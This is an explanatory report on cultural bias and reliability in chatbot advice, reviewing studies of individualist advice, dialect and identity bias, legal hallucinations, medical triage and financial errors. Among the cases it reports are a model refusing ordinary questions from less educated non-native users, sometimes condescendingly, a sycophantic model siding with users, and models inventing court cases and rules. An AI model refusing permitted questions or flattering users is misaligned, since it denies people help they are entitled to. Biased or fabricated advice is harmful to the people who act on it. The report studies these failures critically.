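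Two other models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark for the user's country, taken from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Among countries, the gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and reversed for Japan, at −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. Advice about women's careers and arranged marriage leaned furthest towards individualism. Advice about challenging a manager was instead 0.26 points more deferential than the benchmark.

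The paper illustrates the method with a newly married woman in India whose husband and both families expect her to give up her career. If a reply scores 3.9 and India's benchmark is 2.08, the gap is 1.82. But 2.08 is India's average over all five survey items in the study. For this dilemma, the paper lists India's benchmark as 1.00, which would make the gap 2.90.

A more serious problem is what those items measure. Each dilemma has a single survey item as its benchmark, and four of the five item numbers don't match the paper's labels. The World Values Survey questionnaire shows what interviewers actually asked:

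| Item | Label in the study | Subject of the survey question |
|---|---|---|
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in one's life |

The values suggest that this is more than a harmless slip in the numbering. On the "gender" item, Germany ranks as more traditional than Mexico or South Korea, and on the "divorce" item, the United States ranks as more traditional than India. Those rankings make little sense for attitudes to women's careers and divorce, but are quite plausible for trust in universities and respect for authority. So advice on whether an Indian woman should keep her job is apparently measured against how much Indians trust their universities.

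The 0.76 therefore doesn't measure how far the advice is from local values. Even with the right survey items, it would be hard to interpret, because a 3 means balanced advice on the judges' scale but not on the rescaled survey item.

The scores of the advice itself don't depend on the benchmarks. Replies averaged 4.23 for the American baseline, about 3.9 for Nigeria, about 3.7 for Japan and about 3.0 for India. The models evidently adapted their advice to Indian users, and it scored near the middle of the scale. Advice for Japan was still on the individualist side, so the "reversal" comes from Japan's very high benchmark. The Nigerian figure is partly explained by the fact that a third of the Nigerian prompts were in English and named no country. Those prompts were identical to the American ones, so the models couldn't know that the user was Nigerian.

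The comparison behind the workplace exception is still valid, because the dilemmas about a manager, a doctor and the parents' choice of degree all share one benchmark. The models scored as more deferential towards the manager than towards the doctor or the parents. Jeripity Venkata suggests that they learned this caution from professional advice such as human-resources guides. The caution may also just be sensible, since a manager can fire the user.

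Two more weaknesses affect even the raw scores. The judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's, and no human raters checked either. In most of the dilemmas, the user already leans against the family's wishes ("I do not want to give up my career"), so a sycophantic model that sides with the user would look individualist whatever values it had learned. A fairer set would include users who want to stay and look after their parents while their friends tell them to leave. The study has ten dilemmas, no such controls and a single author. It is reasonable evidence that advice leans towards personal choice, but weak evidence about how far it departs from what people in any country believe.

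### Western and Chinese models

If training text and raters shape a model's values, models from different countries should favour different values. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, a four-page workshop paper by Kan, He and colleagues (2026), reports that Western models consistently prioritised values like "Autonomy" and Chinese models values like "Harmony". The researchers attribute the difference to both pretraining and human feedback.

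Other evidence suggests that models divide less neatly by country. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, cites a cross-cultural evaluation in which models clustered more by how developers had aligned them than by the developers' nationality. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave survey questions to seven models, four of them Chinese, without describing a user. The correlation between any two models' default answers was between 0.59 and 0.93. A user who finds American chatbots too individualistic can't count on a Chinese one to be different.

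### Models' estimates of other people's morals

To adapt its advice to a country, a model must estimate fairly accurately what people there value. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Aliah Zewail and three colleagues asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would respond to a questionnaire about six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the published version compared these estimates with answers from 90,802 people.

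The models overestimated how much people care about these values in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. When the researchers repeated the test in local languages with 4,666 new participants in nine countries, the models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

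The human sample came mostly from an online survey, which probably reached more educated and globally connected people. That might explain some of the error, though such people's views are probably closer to Western opinion and so should be easier for the models to estimate. The GPT models in the study, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are all old. The result matters for advice because a model instructed to respect Moroccan values can only apply its own estimate of them.

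### Should advice match the local majority?

One possible remedy for biased advice is to match it to what most people in the user's country believe. Surveys can measure those beliefs, which also affect what happens to people who act on the advice. A woman in Lagos who defies her parents, for example, may lose her childcare and the help of her relatives, and advice that overlooks this is bad even if she shares none of her parents' values. A company in San Francisco also has no obvious right to decide how much adult children in India owe their parents.

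But some majority opinions are a poor basis for advice. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, report that only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan said in the World Values Survey that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A chatbot that matched local opinion would tell a beaten woman that her husband might have been justified.

Zhou and colleagues argue that there is a general trade-off between making models less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and keeping their answers consistent with human rights. They gave survey questions to five models and used three models to check whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to the paper's abstract, the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce violations.

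That difference appears only in comparison with GPT-4, which had the lowest rate, 11.9%. GPT-3.5, which the researchers consider the most Western of the five models, had a rate of 13.9%, compared with 14.0% for Qwen and 15.6% for BLOOM. When the judges used the human rights declaration of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of all. Some of the violations also have little to do with values. One was the answer that authorities "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from standing in elections, which describes an abuse without approving of it. All five models are old, and the results give little reason to think that a less Western model must respect rights less.

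The Tajik example still shows that some advice should not change to suit local opinion, and human rights are an obvious minimum standard. They are less Western than critics sometimes suggest. African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration in 1948, and Zhou and colleagues found its core principles in the ASEAN, Arab and African charters. But human rights don't settle most everyday dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad while their parents grow old.

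Advising a user who disagrees with local custom is harder. The Indian woman in the dilemma doesn't want to give up her career, and her husband and both families have already told her what is expected. A chatbot that repeats the majority view adds nothing she hasn't heard. But a model that treats every Indian woman as secretly wanting to reject those expectations would be just as wrong about the many who sincerely put family first, and a national average doesn't show which kind of woman is asking.

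It is better for a model to use local opinion as evidence about consequences. "Your husband's parents may stop helping with the children" is useful to the woman whether she decides to work or stay at home, and she can judge whether it is true of her family. The advice still isn't neutral, because the model has to choose which consequences to mention first, but the woman who will live with those consequences can weigh them herself.

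### What naming a country changes

Users can tell a model where they live, or a developer can add the country to the prompt. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, found that this brought the survey answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to local ones in 71–81% of countries and territories. In the rest, it didn't help or made the match worse. Prompts of this kind usually ask the model to answer as a local person would, which is a different task from advising that person. For example, the prompt in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), a later test on open models, begins with "You are a citizen of" and the country's name.

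Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to advice in *The Culture Within*. They built 9,261 everyday situations from a guide to customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do. According to the guide, Indonesians generally put a present aside and open it later. The table shows how often three open models' free-text answers matched the guide.

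| What the model was told | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and the real custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When no country was named, the models scored 22 to 26 points higher on situations from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States than on situations from the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to 7 to 9 points. The tenant in Wellington therefore loses little by not mentioning New Zealand in a question about manners, but leaving it out matters more in a question about the law, as the American court in the first reply shows.

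With the country named and only two options to choose from, the models picked the right one 76–87% of the time. They scored much lower on free-text answers, so multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge overstate how well a model will advise.

The last row shows a cultural version of the false-premise problem. If a user or a retrieved web page states that Indonesians open presents at once, the models usually answer accordingly, even when they answer correctly given only the country. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false statement inside Llama while it was answering, the share of matching answers rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt states no custom. So Llama had the relevant knowledge, but its answers followed the prompt instead. All three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Qwen, the largest of the three, was least affected by the false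 statements.

The benchmark also rewards a kind of stereotyping. It treats a guide's statement that Thais generally avoid direct criticism as the correct basis for advising anyone in Thailand. A reply could lose marks for starting with a question about how the particular colleague likes to receive feedback.

Zhong and colleagues gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent and other details of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, and had the models predict each person's answers to 55 questions. These profiles improved the predictions of five models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with the person's real answers rose only from 0.584 to 0.613. But in 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's prediction was closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Another group member's answers were closer than the person's own about half the time.

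Zhong and colleagues call this "alignment by stereotyping". A statistician who knew only someone's age, education and continent would also guess something close to the group's average, because that guess has the smallest expected error. The result therefore reflects how little a profile reveals as much as it reflects the models. Either way, advice based on the profile will suit typical members of the group and fail those who differ from them.

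Giving a model a conversation instead of a profile reduced the pull towards the group. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. But its predictions about individuals got worse, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.57, lower than when it had no information about the person. Most of the conversations were artificial ones about careers and investments, which may reveal little about someone's views on religion or family. A user who disagrees with local custom would probably do better to say so than to rely on the model to infer it.

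### Asking in another language

Writing in the local language is not a reliable substitute for naming the country. In Jeripity Venkata's test, which named the country in both languages, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data. The judgments varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between countries found in the surveys, and they matched Western populations best.

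In health, a change of language can affect both the values and the quality of an answer. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which models read the same account of a friend's low mood in English or Chinese. In English, they rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found a similar difference among people. The difference between the models' answers could be called cultural adaptation, because it reflected attitudes more common among people who read Chinese. But if the friend needs treatment, the Chinese reader got worse advice. The experiment can't distinguish cultural adaptation from worse advice without a clinical standard, such as whether a doctor would refer the friend.

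Questions with a known answer avoid this ambiguity. *Better to Ask in English* (Yiqiao Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared health answers in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Correctness was about 18% lower on average in the other three languages than in English, and answers were less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. Models have improved a great deal since, so the size of the gap is out of date, but they still do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and Samoan is far rarer there than Spanish, Chinese or Hindi.

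### Dialect, typing errors and identity

Models also respond differently to different dialects of English. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about the writer without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials, they convicted these speakers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard American English. Newer models were mostly positive when asked directly about Black people, so training on human feedback had reduced open prejudice but left the prejudice about dialect in place. The experiment shows that a model can infer a group from a few words of dialect and change its output accordingly, but it tested judgments about writers, not whether they would get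 worse answers.

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues tested how language models answer patients' messages. They added typing errors or extra spaces, or made the tone more hesitant or more dramatic, without changing the medical facts. These changes made four models about 7–9% more likely to recommend that the patient manage the problem at home, with dramatic language having the largest effect. The models also made more mistakes for women than for men.

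Cultural adaptation can't justify these results. A patient with chest pain needs the same care however well they spell, and people whose messages contain typos or sound anxious may include those with limited English, poor eyesight or a frightening symptom. A doctor might reasonably infer anxiety from a dramatic message, but that would be a poor reason to send the patient home.

Some models also give different answers when they are told who is asking. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed short invented biographies before factual questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell for users with less education or weaker English, and fell most for those with both. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. Some refusals were condescending or mimicked broken English.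 Real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations can collect similar information. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test doesn't show how current ones treat such users.

Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues compared several tests for this kind of bias in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025). Models scored about the same on a knowledge test whether they answered as a man or a woman, but the salaries they advised job applicants to request differed greatly by gender. In one example, a model advised a male medical specialist in Denver to ask for $400,000 and a woman with the same qualifications to ask for $280,000.

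The model may have been reproducing a real pay gap, in which case the lower figure would fairly describe what women earn. But it is harmful as advice, because a woman who asks for $280,000 is unlikely to be offered $400,000. Telling the Indian woman to do what most Indians would expect is the same mistake. Both answers recommend what is average for the woman's group, when they should have used that average to warn her what she might face.

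### Where the differences come from

The mix of training text is the most obvious cause. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, most of which came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2%. A model has fewer examples of Samoan grammar, medical terms and family expectations to learn from. This shortage can produce both worse answers and foreign assumptions. *Implicit bias in digital health* adds that a model may have to map a local idea about health onto concepts it learned mainly from English.

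Scarce text can't fully explain whose values shape the advice. The models that Arif and colleagues tested often had information about a custom but didn't apply it until the prompt named the country. Naming the United States changed their internal activity less than naming any other country did, which suggests that the models default to an American setting unless the prompt indicates otherwise. Users can therefore correct part of the problem by naming the country.

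People who rate answers during post-training are another likely influence. According to *AI is changing more than your writing*, an opinion piece from USC Dornsife, companies employ raters in many countries and train them to apply standardised Western criteria. If so, hiring more raters in Lagos would change little unless they could also use their own judgment of what makes a good answer. None of the studies of values above compared the same model before and after post-training, so how much the raters contribute is unknown.

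A model may also do part of its thinking in something close to English. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that it used largely the same features for the concepts in all three languages, with separate features for reading and writing each one, and that the shared concepts led more directly to English words. This sharing lets the model use a fact it learned in English in a Samoan answer. But a reply in fluent Samoan may also carry assumptions learned from English text, and the tenant could not tell from the wording.

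## What happens in legal, medical and financial advice?

Someone in debt asks a chatbot which bill to pay first, and it recommends the one with the highest interest rate. That would be good advice for two credit cards, but if the other bill is the rent, following it could lead to eviction. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes models making this mistake in a 2026 test. The answer leaves out a qualification and treats the user's short account as complete, with no sign of either problem in its tone, even though it contains no invented facts.

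A test that gives the model a full list of the person's debts can catch the missing rent, but it can't show whether a real debtor would have mentioned the rent or acted on a warning about it. How well a model performs alone and how well a person does with its help are therefore separate measurements, and they can differ widely.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that combine a language model with retrieval from a database of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims on three products in spring 2024.

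The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered the list before testing the tools, so that they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Another 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, who had not seen their grades, agreed with 85.4% of a sample of 48.

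An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate, as a share of all questions, is about as low as that of Lexis+ AI, mainly because it so often failed to give a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 47% of its remaining answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. The published figures behind these percentages are rounded, and those for Ask Practical Law AI add up to only 98%. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which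 gave them more chances to contain an error.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no database to search. The comparison probably favors them slightly, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". The products have had more than two years to improve since then, so the rates are a poor guide to what a law firm would buy today, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

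### A real case that doesn't support the claim

A lawyer can expose an invented case fairly easily, since a search for its name will find nothing. Magesh and colleagues were more worried about "misgrounded" answers, which cite real cases that do not support their claims. For example, an answer from Westlaw's tool misdescribed *Robers v. United States*, a real case. According to the answer, the US Supreme Court had treated collateral returned to a lender as a return of part of the loan money, but the Court held the opposite.

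Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, citing *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. The judgment does describe the law, because judges set out a statute before ruling on it, so a program that matches text could find the right page and still miss the ruling. Other answers attributed a party's arguments or actions to the court, or relied on decisions that a higher court had overruled.

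A link can make a confused answer look checked. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI returned a real decision written by another judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the seller's narrow sense. Finding the error would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, because a lawyer would have to open the case and check who signed it or, in the Missouri example, read to the end.

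### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records that the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT for federal decisions because their research subscription did not fully cover them. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included quotations from them.

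When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. He punished them mainly for what they did after the cases were questioned. A model that invents a case can also invent its text, so asking the same chatbot for a copy doesn't verify that the case exists.

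People can now encounter legal cases invented by AI without opening a chatbot. In November 2026, two High Court judges in London criticised a senior crown prosecutor who had cited a non-existent case. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the *Guardian* as saying it understands that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated AI material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had roughly tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill.

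### Why the count is not a rate

The rise in filings with invented cases doesn't show that models or lawyers are getting worse. Nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI, so the share with invented cases can't be calculated. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew from 100,000 to a million in a year while that share fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, the number of bad filings would still rise from 500 to 2,000.

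The numerator is uncertain as well. A case enters the database only if somebody noticed the problem, a judge wrote about it, and Charlotin found the case or was told about it. The database therefore misses filings that an overworked opponent never checked and filings in cases that settled early. Judges who have read about fake citations presumably look harder for them, which would raise the count even if fake citations were no more common. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cautions that a crowd-sourced list can't be definitive. The large American share may partly reflect where contributors look.

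Counts of affected cases in Britain depend heavily on definitions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by a barrister, reached 100 in October 2026 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a separate search of published judgments, which found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. In one of those, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The court objected strongly, but the case involved no fake law.

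The database shows that AI-generated fake cases have appeared in legal proceedings in many countries, and that warnings since 2023 have not ended the problem. But a lawyer can't use it to estimate how likely the next AI-assisted brief is to contain a fake case.

### One material hallucination, no credit

A benchmark can measure what share of the problems a model misses, because the total is known. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, built one from the kind of work it wants its products to do. A model might receive a set of contracts and an internal memo, and be asked to report what happens to each contract if the company changes hands. LawNext (2026) describes one task with 57 marking criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey had planted in the documents. A model completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Harvey's reason is that a deal memo that misses two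 of ten serious risks is not 80% useful, since either one could wreck the transaction.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies this rule to 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law and adds a check for hallucinations against the task's documents. One material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, cancels all credit for the task. Three judge models grade the work, and the score is the average share of judges who found every criterion met. These were some of the results in early December 2026:

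| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

All five models ran at their highest setting, and the leader, a legal version of OpenAI's model, also had a built-in legal search index. The gap between the first two columns of figures arises mostly because a task counts as complete only if it meets every criterion. If failures were independent, a model that met 94.4% of criteria would complete a task with 57 of them only about 4% of the time. Work that misses some criteria can still be useful. A lawyer who reviews every draft might be glad of one that is 94% complete, but one who planned to send it straight to the client should care much more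 about the 20.8% completion rate.

Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, met more of the criteria than any other model in the table and would have ranked first on completeness alone, but it also misled the reader most often. Invented facts now cause few of the OpenAI models' failures. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so it can have lost credit for them on at most about three tasks in a hundred, and nearly all of its failures came from unmet criteria, such as not raising a risk it should have. Judge models are usually poor at spotting omissions, but here the criteria list what to look for.

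The leaderboard includes no human lawyers, so it doesn't show how often a competent junior would meet all 57 criteria. It also measures what the model produces from a complete file, while the tenant in Wellington has only one letter and no training in what to ask.

### Patients with a chatbot

The clearest evidence of the gap between a model and its user comes from medicine. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and each participant imagined being the patient. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they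 normally would, often a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. A hospital that had looked only at the 94.9% figure would have expected a large benefit.

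Many users left out symptoms that the scenario had given them, so the model assessed a different and vaguer case. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, often alongside wrong ones, but only about a third of the users' final answers included one. Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but the model told one to go to hospital at once and the other to lie down in a dark room.

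The comparison is slightly unfair to the users, because the model tested alone read a tidy description written by doctors, while the users had to decide which parts of it to pass on. Real patients also have to choose what to tell the model, because nobody writes up their case for them first. They would know their own symptoms better than someone reading about them, though they might be frightened or in pain. Even without users, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so a perfect conversation would still have left many people with bad advice about whether to seek help.

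All three models date from spring 2024, before the reasoning models, and newer assistants may well ask better questions, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to them. Repeating the study with the same design, 2026 models and real users would show how much of the gap has closed, which testing the models alone cannot do.

### Grading medical advice with doctors' criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench to measure some of what was missing in those conversations. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. Doctors wrote marking criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion positive or negative points. A judge model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

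In an invented example, a user writes that they have a terrible headache. The criteria might give 10 points for saying which signs need emergency care, 5 for asking how suddenly the headache began and 3 for plain language, and deduct 8 for advising the user to wait a week. A reply that lists the emergency signs in plain language but asks nothing earns 13 of 18 points, or 72%. Seeking context is one of the benchmark's themes, so a model that never asks will lose points across many conversations. The benchmark improves on exams in this respect, because exam questions include every necessary fact.

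When OpenAI released the benchmark in May 2025, its o3 model scored 60% and GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study, scored 32%. Replies lose points for omissions as well as errors, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the advice was wrong. Those models are long out of date, but the scores suggest that GPT-4o was much better at answering exam questions than at giving good advice.

HealthBench stops after one reply. A model earns its 5 points for asking how suddenly the headache began, but it never receives an answer or has to use one. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a worried person would understand the emergency signs or act on them. It measures behaviour that ought to help the user, which makes it closer to the Oxford result than an exam score is, but it doesn't measure what happens to the user.

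### An AI system that outscored doctors

By contrast, results that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 seem to favor its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, over doctors. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, starting with limited information, then asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the doctors, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

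The doctors scored only 36% partly because the journal chooses difficult cases, which generalists would normally refer to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system also did better on those, by 33 points. Microsoft was testing its own product, but that is unlikely to explain such a large lead.

The two studies are compatible, because the Oxford users had to decide what to mention, while Microsoft's system decided what to ask. A model that asks the questions could uncover a symptom the patient forgot to mention, which is probably the best reason to expect newer assistants to do better than GPT-4o did. But a simulated case supplies a usable answer to every question and any test result on request, whereas a patient at home may misunderstand the question and has no laboratory. People may also type a false detail that the model accepts, or make spelling mistakes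 that change its advice. The simulation also ends once the diagnosis is correct, but the Oxford participants often had the right condition on the screen and did not use it.

Microsoft's study is more relevant to doctors who use such a system at work. The Oxford study comes closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to go to hospital, although it tested old models.

### Where the 57% figure comes from

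In September 2026 news outlets reported that AI models get 57% of financial questions wrong. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, took the figure from the *Financial Times*, which got it from the British company Saturn. Saturn had asked 18 models 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt, mortgages and similar topics, five times each. The 57% figure excludes one retired model, so it is based on 17 models and about 10,300 answers.

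Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers. It has more than 750 firms as customers, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), the report behind that headline, says the company's own "domain team" did the testing. Saturn stands to gain if people distrust ordinary chatbots and go to an adviser who uses its product, and its chief executive also used the results to call for regulation of AI advice. This doesn't make the figures false, but it is a reason to look closely at how the answers were marked.

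As in the Harvey benchmark, an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Randall gives the reasons for some of the failures. The last column below converts the frequency of each reason into a share of all answers, assuming each failed answer has one main reason.

| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
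| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Used outdated rules | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half of the failures, or about 32% of all answers, were incomplete. Roughly a quarter of all answers therefore failed for other reasons. "Everything else" presumably includes the wrong calculations that Actuarial Post mentions. "57% wrong or incomplete" would be more accurate than "57% wrong". Each retelling simplified the result a little. Actuarial Post's headline calls all the failures "inaccurate", and the Chinese report applies the 88% failure rate to questions with multi-step calculations, whereas Randall describes the hard questions as scenarios with several parts, interacting tax rules and precise figures.

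Incomplete answers can harm people, such as the debtor with rent to pay. Outright errors could also be expensive. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension tax rule wrong in a way that could have cost a saver £17,500. A Claude model invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans, and a Gemini model assured a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score, although it could.

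Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Haiku 4.5, which is free, did worst, failing 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, failing 39% of the time overall and 67% on hard questions. People who can't afford an adviser are probably the least likely to pay for a chatbot, so they probably face the most errors. The list of models was already slightly out of date when the report came out, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Newer models tended to do better in Saturn's test.

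In September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. All six made repeated factual errors, including giving the wrong annual limit for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account. Which? also found that, on legal questions, the tools often overlooked that rules can differ between parts of the United Kingdom.

Investment advice can also be factually correct but poor. Researchers at King's College London had nine language models and 190 professional advisers recommend portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose more cautious portfolios than the advisers did, but this reduced long-term volatility only slightly. The researchers estimated that an investor could miss out on up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years. The advisers' fees would have offset much of the difference,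 so a client who followed the chatbot might not have ended up much worse off. A test like Saturn's, which checks for missing rules and figures, would not detect this kind of caution.

### Who finds the error and who pays for it

Court filings, unlike most advice, go to an opponent with a strong reason to check them. A judge also reads them, and the result is often a public record. That is why there is a database of fake cases cited in court but nothing comparable for fake pension rules. The database therefore does not show that lawyers' use of AI is unusually unreliable.

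Fabricated cases also harm people other than the person who cites them. The lawyers in *Mata* paid $5,000, but their opponents had to look for six cases that didn't exist. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York, who complained that such filings waste the court's and the other side's time and money, and may harm the judges whose names appear on fake opinions. People without a lawyer can lose more. Charlotin's list includes someone in Maine who represented themselves against a mortgage company in 2023 and cited two fabricated cases. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered them to pay legal costs.

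Medical advice has no opposing party to check it. A doctor may catch a wrong diagnosis, but only if the patient sees one, and the most dangerous advice is to stay at home. A patient who gets worse may never learn whether the chatbot's advice was to blame. The Oxford researchers could recognise the mistakes because doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. The person who follows the advice bears the harm, and may have left out the deciding symptom without knowing that it mattered.

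Financial errors can take years to surface, although the saver with the £17,500 charge would get a letter from the tax office. Some people seek a second opinion, but often late. 金融界 reports that Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell said clients had asked advisers whether odd steps suggested by an AI had already done any damage. According to Actuarial Post, Britain's financial regulator has warned that people who take advice from AI have no protection if it goes wrong.

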